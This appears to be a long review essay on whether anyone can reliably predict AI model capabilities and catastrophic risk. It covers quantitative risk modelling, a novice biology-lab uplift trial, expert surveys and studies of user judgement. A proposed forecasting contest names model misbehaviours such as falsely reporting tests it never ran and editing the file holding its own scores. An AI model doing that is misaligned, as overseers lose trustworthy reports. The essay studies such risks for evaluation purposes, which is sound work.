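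Weidinger and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that respected sciences of measurement started out in the same condition. Early thermometers gave inconsistent readings until their makers found a liquid that behaved reliably, and people learned what temperature was by calibrating them. The car industry at first blamed drivers for accidents. Later it began to measure how well a car protects the people inside it and, in Europe, pedestrians and cyclists too.

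The history of the thermometer does show that disagreement among testers is no reason to give up on testing. But ice melted at the same temperature for every thermometer maker, whereas developers replace their models every few months. Weidinger and colleagues themselves observe that tests go out of date almost as fast, and they recommend comparing test results with what happens after release, as drug regulators do. Reports to an American database helped reveal that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause inflammation of the heart, and officials changed the recommended dosage for boys aged 12 to 17. Evaluators could correct their tests in this way for harms that are fairly common and survivable for society, but they can't use this method to find out whether a test correctly predicts that a model would help somebody start a pandemic.

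## The claim that assessors need subject knowledge and risk analysis

METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. An evaluator could check whether the questions were fair and the scoring sound. But to tell a health minister whether o3 would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, she would need to know how beginners usually kill their cell cultures, which of those mistakes written advice can prevent, and which materials suppliers won't sell to strangers. The test doesn't cover any of this, and virologists learn much of it only by working in laboratories.

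People in biology, security and risk analysis conclude that an assessor must know the setting where the harm would happen. For example, a hospital's network manager knows whether a stolen password gives access to patient records or only to information that isn't sensitive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* therefore calls capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves.

A specialist usually knows only one part of the path to harm, so somebody also has to put the parts together. Nuclear engineers do this by breaking an accident down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in a 1975 study of reactor accidents. American aviation rules also set limits in terms of probability, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once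 in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. If assessors could do such calculations for AI, they could tell the minister how likely the harm was, and she could compare it with the risks she already regulates.

### Multiplying the steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to AI. They choose a scenario, defined by the kind of attacker, target and attack, and split it into steps. They then estimate each step without AI and ask how much an AI model of a given ability would change it.

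Suppose criminals want to lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. These invented figures give their chance of succeeding at each step if they have succeeded at every earlier step.

| Step | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| They get into the network | 30% | 30% |
| Their malware runs without being caught | 25% | 35% |
| They reach the patient records | 40% | 40% |
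| The hospital pays | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The bottom row is the product of the others. Without the AI model, it is 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.015. If 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, they will succeed about three times. At $2 million per ransom, the expected cost is $6 million a year.

The AI model helps with only one step, but that raises the expected cost to $8.4 million. If it also saves the criminals enough time for each group to make 15 attempts instead of 10, the cost rises to $12.6 million. An evaluator who tested only how well the model writes malware would have missed this second, larger effect, but a police officer who investigates these groups might have expected it.

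The calculation is simple, but it is easy to get the inputs wrong. Suppose the 25% for malware came from a survey of all hospitals. Half of them are careless, so criminals get in 50% of the time and their malware would survive 45% of the time. The other half are careful, with figures of 10% and 5%. The averages are 30% and 25%, as in the table, but most break-ins happen at careless hospitals, where malware is also more likely to survive. The chance of both steps is therefore 11.5%, while multiplying the averages gives only 7.5%. An assessor would need to know hospitals, as well as arithmetic, to see that gullible staff and poor monitoring tend to go together.

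AI makes this problem worse, because a model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. An analyst who wants to allow for such connections has to consider every pair of steps, which means ten pairs for five steps and 45 for ten. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current risk models treat the estimates for the steps as independent, seldom with good reason.

Leaving out a route also makes the total too low. If criminals who fail to trick the staff can get in through a software flaw 20% of the time, their chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 44%, not 30%. Murray and colleagues' example lists of attackers, targets and attacks combine to give 560 possible scenarios. They model only a small selection, mainly those that resemble past attacks, and acknowledge that this may leave out new kinds.

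### Where the numbers come from

An analyst can look up how often criminals have succeeded at a few of the steps. But records of attacks seldom show whether an AI model helped, so she has to ask experts how much difference a model would make.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for a single step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In that step, a criminal group that has already tricked an employee of a large company gets its malware to work. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%, the same as in the invented example. The researchers then showed security experts five hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated the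 criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it with their group for five minutes, and revised it.

The experts thought that the models available at the time would raise the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide mostly because the two groups disagreed. On a puzzle that had taken the best human team about four hours, three people in one group gave final estimates of 55–60%, while two in the other gave 33%. In the invented example, the criminals would have about a 3.5% chance of getting their ransom at the higher estimates and about 2% at the lower one.

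The first group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. The second replied that real malware development is messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. The groups disagreed about what the puzzles meant for real crime, so another puzzle would not have settled the dispute.

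The pilot also shows how hard it is to get good estimates. The researchers invited twenty experts, and seven answered all the questions. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Group discussion may also have made members look more certain than they were. One person in the higher group raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after talking with two colleagues, whose first estimates were 55% and 60%.

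A fuller study would allow more time, but it needs people who understand both AI and the relevant kind of harm, and there are few of them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues say that a single risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. They tested one of their reviewers, a security specialist, by sending him twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he wasn't just being agreeable. But the test covered only one reviewer, and it didn't show whether he could estimate the probabilities accurately himself.

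Because such people are scarce, the same researchers also had a language model play five security experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates rose sensibly as the tasks got harder and were close to those of one of two groups of human experts. This is limited support for the method, since the human groups disagreed with each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also warns that asking language models how dangerous language models are is somewhat circular.

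Participants in the workshop behind that report suggested another substitute, superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. They know how to think about probabilities, but they may not know what makes a particular step of a cyber attack difficult. The participants did not settle whether such generalists could estimate how much an AI model would help with one.

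### A trial in a real laboratory

Researchers can sometimes measure a step instead of asking people to guess it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues let 153 people use a laboratory near Boston for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

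Each participant had to learn five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small amounts of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. They received no instructions and had to work out which chemicals to order from a list that included useless ones. The staff who tested their samples did not know who had used AI.

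The researchers chose their main measure beforehand: how many people completed the three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

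The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the group with AI, 69% kept the cells alive through the required three rounds of growth, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few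 people had succeeded, which is another reason for caution.

### Why good answers did not settle it

A virologist could not have confidently predicted this pattern by reading the models' answers. She might have thought many of them excellent, partly because she would have filled in whatever they left out. A beginner can't do that, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants who asked how to keep cells alive got step-by-step instructions they could follow, but when they asked about assembling DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and chemicals. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to order the right ones.

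The participants were poor judges too. Between the second week and the eighth, those using AI came to think it helped them less, while those who weren't allowed to use it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups called YouTube the most useful resource. Using the models made people less impressed by them, but these users couldn't know how they would have done without AI. AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, and only the comparison between the groups revealed that benefit.

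People who used AI more heavily were not clearly more likely to succeed with the cells, either. Using the models more may have given little extra help, or the heavy users may have been those who had got stuck. The four hours of AI training that everyone received may also have been too little for them to learn to use it well.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests using trials like this to check individual parts of a risk model, but the result applies only to people and models like those in the trial. Unlike the participants, a real amateur would have to buy equipment and find materials in secret. A real attacker might have more than eight weeks, or a degree in biology. Trained biologists are better at recognising wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions, so AI may help them more than it helps beginners. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate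 of the worst case.

The trial also used models from mid-2025. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the second half. Companies have since released several generations of more capable models. A new model that made fewer mistakes with DNA could remove the obstacle that stopped most participants, and an assessor would have to run another trial to find out.

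### What the experts had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey. Hong and colleagues report the forecast that 12% of participants would complete the three central tasks without AI and 27% would with it.

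The forecast implied that 21 of the 77 in the AI group would succeed, about five times the four who did. The forecasters may still have been right that AI helps. They expected it to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just inside the range that the trial could not rule out. But a risk analyst who used the forecast of 27% for this step would have estimated the risk from the whole chain at about five times what the measured rate gives.

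Some of the usual assumptions about which tasks are difficult proved wrong, which is a bigger problem for the subject specialists. After consulting experts and running a pilot, Hong and colleagues expected beginners to do better than they did at assembling DNA and producing a virus. Beginners did much better than expected at keeping cells alive, a skill that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor at the bench. Specialists with long experience may have forgotten which parts of their work are hard to learn, and they rarely see a complete beginner attempt these tasks without help.

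One trial can't show how good these people's forecasts are in general, but this one shows that knowing how to do something is different from knowing how often others will manage it. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires rapid feedback. A virologist gets that from her own experiments, but she gets almost no feedback on how amateurs do with a chatbot.

### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

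Surveys of experts raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers.

Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Both criteria are sensible ways to find people who know the subject, but neither requires a person to have ever made a correct prediction. Someone could have spent two years writing good policy papers about AI without learning anything about how often criminals succeed in attacking hospitals.

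The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies did nothing new was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, it was 21.5%, falling to 12% with practical, affordable precautions.

These figures are hard to interpret. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Computer crime could plausibly cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so two panellists who both said 10% may have had very different events in mind. The risks are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they mostly shared the same causes, it might be closer to 20%. Saeri and colleagues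 did not ask about this and warn readers not to infer it.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists may worry about AI risk more than other experts do, because they volunteered for the survey. Each panellist also rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues describe the panellists as specialists, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In forecasting tournaments on far larger catastrophes, such as one that kills 800 million people, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap between those estimates and the panel's must come from the different definitions of catastrophe, and nobody yet knows how much comes from the difference between specialists and forecasters.

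The superforecasters are not obviously right either. They earned their reputation on questions settled within a few months or years, mostly about familiar kinds of events, such as elections. Expecting things to stay much the same works well on most such questions, but it could mislead forecasters if AI changed the world faster than anything before it.

### Whether anyone's numbers are good enough

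A sceptic could conclude from this that nobody is yet an expert on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate. An insurer can check a flood model against a century of floods, but the catastrophes that worry AI assessors haven't happened. Assessors therefore have no record to check their models against, and the models may contain errors that their makers can't detect.

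Risk models multiply uncertain estimates, which adds to the sceptic's case. If each of the four probabilities in the hospital example could be as low as half or as high as double the estimate, the criminals' chance of success could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 24%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues deal with uncertainty by asking each expert for a lowest and a highest plausible value as well as a best guess. A program picks a value for every step from one expert's ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but if all the experts overestimate how easily criminals succeed, as forecasters overestimated the novices in Boston, the errors will multiply.

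The main reply is that companies and governments have to judge whether the risk is acceptable anyway when they decide to release a model or stop its release. If they don't write down a probability, their reasoning is harder to criticise. If a company says only that its model gives attackers no "significant" help, nobody can show that it was wrong. But if it predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some kind of attack by ten, and the damage stays the same, people can go back and find out which estimate was at fault.

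Some decisions also don't require an accurate total. In the hospital example, a safeguard that halves the chance of any one step halves the expected cost, whether the true cost is $1 million or $100 million. So a hospital that can afford only one of two safeguards can compare them without knowing the true cost. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes a similar point about risk models that give different totals for the damage but rank the safeguards in the same order.

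The sceptic has a stronger case when a regulator wants to enforce a limit, such as no more than a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic each year. Whether a model meets the limit then depends on a number that nobody can check. Analysts can model only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their totals tend to leave out part of the risk. If their estimates for each step are sound, they may be able to show that a model is too dangerous to release, but it will be much harder to show that one is safe enough.

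## How well users and researchers predict what a model will do

Anyone can check a prediction that a model will get a particular sum right, which isn't yet possible for a forecast of an AI catastrophe. If using models makes people experts at judging them, heavy users should make more accurate predictions of this checkable kind than people who rarely use chatbots. Researchers have tested several kinds of prediction, with very different results.

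### From one answer to the next

A business owner who wants a chatbot to answer her customers' emails can't test it on every email, so she tries it on a few and guesses how it will do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make this guess.

A more capable model can serve its user worse. Suppose one model answers every arithmetic question correctly but can do nothing else. A second model is just as good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user soon sees that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so she uses it only for that and gets only right answers. She sees the second model solve hard calculus problems and concludes that it can do all of mathematics. If she then gives it arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable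 questions in equal numbers, it will get a third of them wrong.

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise about what a language model can do. They asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had done on a different question, then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, they often reasoned as they might about a student, as in one participant's comment that "This question is just math, it should know".

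People often go wrong when they use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but when asked which of two people had done something clearly wrong, it failed to pick the one who had stabbed somebody. In both cases, participants who saw a right answer to the first question became more confident that the model would get the second right. In a small additional experiment on chemistry and logic, people predicted other people's answers better than they predicted a model's.

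Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They trained a program to imitate the participants' beliefs and scored each model on how well those beliefs matched its answers. The scores depended on how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. When the two mistakes were equally bad, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.57, and Alpaca the worst, 0.47. When trusting a wrong answer was 99 times as bad, so that using the model made sense only if one was at least 99% sure its answer was right, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 the worst, 0.379.

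The order reverses because the score in the second case depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. People who try GPT-4 mostly see it succeed, so they also expect it to succeed on the questions it gets wrong.

The difference is very small, though. On the questions each model got wrong, the imitated participants gave GPT-4 roughly a 38% chance of being wrong and Alpaca 39%. The difference also comes from a program imitating people, not from anyone's decisions about when to use GPT-4. Both models are also old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Most importantly, Vafa and colleagues did not separate heavy users from beginners, so although their results show that people's ordinary intuitions about models are often wrong, they don't show whether practice corrects them.

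### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Those participants had to predict an answer they hadn't seen. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people an easier task. They showed them a model's answer and its explanation, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants judged multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, or trivia answers from GPT-4o mini.

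For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' usual explanations were more confident in the right answer 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models assign a probability to each possible answer, and in such a pair this probability was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. An assessor with grey-box access can read these probabilities, but an ordinary user sees only the explanation, which may be worded just as confidently when the answer is wrong.

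Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling them apart when the analysis included only judgements in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence. The participants responded sensibly when a model's wording showed doubt, but the usual explanations didn't express doubt where it was needed.

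Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. A physicist would probably do better on the physics questions. The researchers had also picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. People may have had reason to expect a higher score, which could explain some of the participants' overconfidence in the models, but not why they could hardly tell good answers from bad ones.

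Newer work has updated the figures for models but not for people. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and finds that, given one right and one wrong answer, models are more confident in the right one about 70–85% of the time. In one example, reducing a model's errors from 25% to 5% would mean withholding more than half of its correct answers.

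Knowing more about AI does not seem to prevent overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people in the United States use GPT-4o to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test. They got about 13 right on average, three more than a comparable group had managed without AI. But their average estimate of their own score was 16.5, and nobody scored above 16. People with higher scores on a test of AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

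This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people better judges. But the literacy test asked people to rate their own knowledge, so it may partly have identified those who rate themselves highly at everything. It also didn't measure how many hours they had spent with models. Participants were judging their own work with a model, not the model alone, although they had similarly high expectations of the model alone, guessing that it would score about 16.5.

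The published version of the research has two experiments with about 500 people. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the overestimates. Today's models would probably solve more of the problems than GPT-4o did, so a guess of 16.5 might be about right even if nobody had learned to tell a model's good answers from its bad ones.

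*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links "heavy or unreflective" use of AI with poorer judgement of one's own accuracy. Instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that would normally make people stop and check, especially if they are new to a subject. But the finding groups heavy use with unreflective use, so it doesn't show how well someone who uses a model heavily but checks everything it writes would judge their own accuracy.

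### Developers who misjudged the time AI saved

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested whether experienced programmers, who can run a model's code and see whether it works, knew how much time AI saved them. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and had them list 246 tasks that needed doing. They then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

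The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought the reduction had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. The researchers also asked economists and machine learning experts for forecasts. The table shows what each figure would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Forecast or result | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists' forecast | 37 minutes |
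| 54 machine learning experts' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 71 minutes |

With so few developers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even 2% is far from the 20% time saving they believed in. The developers typically already had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with language models. Those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

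The finding that AI slows developers down is probably out of date. METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these results unreliable because developers who expected AI to help them most tended to avoid the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say how much more.

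A less direct estimate is much higher. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that AI had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

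A developer who says today that AI saves her a lot of time may well be right. But the first trial showed that developers could sincerely believe this when it was false, and the follow-up doesn't show that they have become better at judging whether it's true. The effect may also be getting harder to measure, because the people who rely most on AI are the least willing to work without it for comparison.

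### Readers who recognise machine writing

The best evidence that heavy use teaches people something about models comes from a task other than prediction. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) asked people to tell articles written by AI from articles in publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*.

Russell and colleagues first asked five people to judge whether each of 60 articles was written by a human or by AI. GPT-4o had written half of them. Four of the five people never used language models, or didn't use them for writing. These four caught 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about half of the human ones as AI, so they did little better than chance, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth person edited AI-written text every day and got nearly everything right. The researchers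 then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth person's, who did about as well. The majority vote of these five experienced users was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

The experienced users knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas the others suspected any fancy word. The experienced users also knew that human writers make more grammatical mistakes than models, while the others believed the opposite. The researchers tried to make the task harder by having models paraphrase some of the articles. They also paid the five experienced users for a list of the clues they used, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid those clues when writing the last set of 60 articles. The five users' majority vote was still correct for every article in that set.

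A majority vote makes a group look more accurate than its individual members. If five people each judge 93% of articles correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99.7% of the time. The experienced users each caught between 59% and 97% of the AI articles. The user with the lowest score did well on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but relied increasingly on contractions and slang as signs of a human author. o1-pro also used contractions and slang, and this user caught only 17% of its articles, and none once the researchers had told the model to hide the usual clues.

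The other four still recognised most of o1-pro's articles, although none of the five had used a model like it before. So the skill carried over to a new model for most of them. But five people are a small sample, and the researchers chose four of them because they resembled one who had already done very well. The five also used models for work such as editing and copywriting, so skill with prose may account for some of their success. Companies have released several generations of models since, and the clues may have changed again.

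### What people find out afterwards

Russell and colleagues never told the readers which articles they had misjudged. But a copywriter who asks ChatGPT for drafts every day, and also reads what people write, sees hundreds of examples of each and knows which is which. Models also keep overusing the same words, so she has a regular pattern to learn. These conditions are close to what Kahneman and Klein require for skilled intuition.

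People don't get such lessons from most of the other tasks. Someone who never checks a chatbot's answers won't learn which ones are right, however many questions she asks. In HIIT's version of the university's announcement, Fernandes gives a similar explanation for her results, saying that people who use current AI tools are "not learning about" their mistakes. A developer who finishes a task in 70 minutes with AI doesn't see how long it would have taken her without it.

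Becker and colleagues' trial supports this explanation especially well because the same developers made two kinds of prediction. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the measured times at 0.64 when they used AI and 0.59 when they didn't, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Developers find out how long a task took every time they finish one, but they had no such experience of how much time AI saved, and they were wrong even about whether it saved any.

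This is still an explanation after the fact, and the studies differ in other ways, including how researchers chose participants. Researchers could test the explanation by having two groups use the same model for a month and guess each day which of its answers were right, then giving only one group the correct answers. If feedback is what matters, that group should improve a great deal and the other hardly at all, however many hours it spends using the model.

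If the explanation is right, an assessor should ask a heavy user both how long she has used models and what she has been able to check. A programmer who always reruns the tests will learn how often a model falsely claims that they passed, but not how often it hides a flaw in code that passes them, unless somebody later finds the flaw and tells her.

### How the specialists did

In Becker and colleagues' trial, the economists' and machine learning experts' forecasts were off by 57 or 58 percentage points, compared with 43 for the developers' forecasts. The economists and machine learning experts had read a detailed description of the experiment, including the projects and how many of the developers had used AI tools before, and they would be paid more for accurate forecasts. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI companies, but as a group they did no better than the economists,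 so their knowledge of how models work didn't help them here.

The forecasters had reasons for their optimism. Earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for programming tasks by 21% or 56%, although those tasks were artificial, and one was so common that the models' training data probably included many examples of it. The forecasters also had to predict only one number. All 88 read the same evidence and expected too much, so they may have shared a single mistake, which would be weak evidence of how they would do on other questions. They were also predicting how a tool would affect people at work, which most of them don't study. The biologists and forecasters who expected too much from the novices in Boston had a similar difficulty.

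Researchers might predict a model's behaviour better by measuring its internal activity than by relying on intuition. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training that Dalrymple cites in support of his view. After such training, a model may give an alarming answer to one test question and a harmless answer to another. They recorded a model's activations as it read the test questions before the training, and from these they could predict, to some extent, how it would score on particular questions afterwards.

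People who study models' internals hope to make this sort of prediction, but this one came from applying a statistical method to a kind of training the researchers had chosen themselves. It doesn't show that an interpretability researcher could examine an unfamiliar commercial model and predict how it would behave.

### A comparison of users, researchers and evaluators

None of these studies compared how well heavy users, interpretability researchers and evaluators predict what the same new model will do in situations that matter for safety. Such a comparison would extend the blind test proposed earlier for Dalrymple's two-hour claim.

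Suppose a developer lends researchers an unreleased model. The researchers choose 40 kinds of behaviour, such as reporting a test the model never ran, editing the file that holds its own scores, or continuing an attack after learning that the target is real. They measure how often each occurs in 500 trials. Before seeing the results, forecasters write down the percentage of trials in which they expect each behaviour to occur.

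It would be hard to make the contest fair, because the groups work in different ways. If the interpretability researchers won after examining the weights, their success might be due more to that access than to their expertise. So everyone should forecast twice, once after two hours of conversation with the model and again after a week of working in their own way. The first forecasts would show who learns most from the same evidence, and the second would show how much each group gains from its own methods. The evaluators could run tests during that week, but not the tests used for scoring, because they would then already know the results.

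The researchers could score each forecast by its squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones. Suppose the model falsely reports a test in 30% of trials. A user who predicted 10% has an error of 0.20² = 0.04, and an evaluator who predicted 25% has an error of 0.05² = 0.0025. But if the developer's previous model did this 28% of the time, anyone who repeated that figure would have a lower error than either of them, 0.02² = 0.0004. A group that can't do better than this hasn't shown that it knows anything specific to the new model.

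The number of behaviours matters as much as the number of forecasters. If heavy users beat the previous model's figures on 26 of the 40 behaviours, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because someone with an even chance on each would do at least that well only about 4% of the time. But that calculation assumes the behaviours are independent, and they may not be, since several could be different ways of lying about finished work. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the comparison with models from several companies.

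The researchers should also ask the forecasters how confident they are. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the experienced ones, so an official choosing between two assessors would want to know whether confidence predicts accuracy in either group. If the researchers told everyone the results after each model, the forecasters would get feedback that ordinary use seldom provides. Four or five models should be enough to show whether any group was improving.

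## What ordinary use can and cannot reveal about a dangerous model

The comparison proposed above would only work for behaviours that occur often enough to count in 500 trials, and some dangers may be far rarer. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million. If p is the chance in each conversation, a user has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of seeing the behaviour at least once in n conversations. After 1,000 conversations, that chance is about 0.1%. But 10,000 users with 1,000 conversations each would have ten million in total. Together they should see the behaviour about ten times, and the chance that none of them sees it is only about 1 in 22,000.

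Popular products have far more users than that. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, a behaviour that occurs in one in a million conversations would appear about 500 times a week. One person who had a conversation every day would wait about 2,700 years on average to see it.

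Heavy users do see moderately rare behaviours. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model, describes a search of 250,000 conversations from early testing. Claude expressed apparent distress in 1,195 of them, or about one in 209. Someone who had 1,000 conversations with a similar mix of topics and users would have a better than 99% chance of seeing this. But the distress mostly came up in particular situations, such as when a user was in distress or asked about Claude's nature. A programmer who only asked for code could have many more conversations and never see it.

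### What a clean record rules out

A user who has never seen a model do something harmful can work out how common the behaviour might still be. If it occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

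After 1,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.3%. That may reassure her about her own next conversation, but if the model has a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 incidents a day. To bring the bound down to one in a million, she would need three million clean conversations, which would take her more than 800 years at ten a day.

The rule also holds only if her conversations are independent samples of the ones she wants to know about, and in ordinary use they seldom are. If she has asked for much the same spreadsheet formula 1,000 times, she has learned little about how the model answers a suicidal teenager or a criminal.

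It also assumes that she recognises the behaviour whenever it happens. If she notices only one case in five, her bound rises fivefold, to 1.5%. She might never notice flaws in a program she can't read, or false claims about a subject she doesn't know, in which case her clean record gives no bound on how often they occur.

### Learning from near misses

A user who asks for something dangerous and gets a refusal can't tell how often the model would refuse the same request. Models choose their words partly at random, so the request might succeed once in 500 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to estimate dangers too rare to appear in a test. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce the harmful behaviour, even if the model refuses nearly every time.

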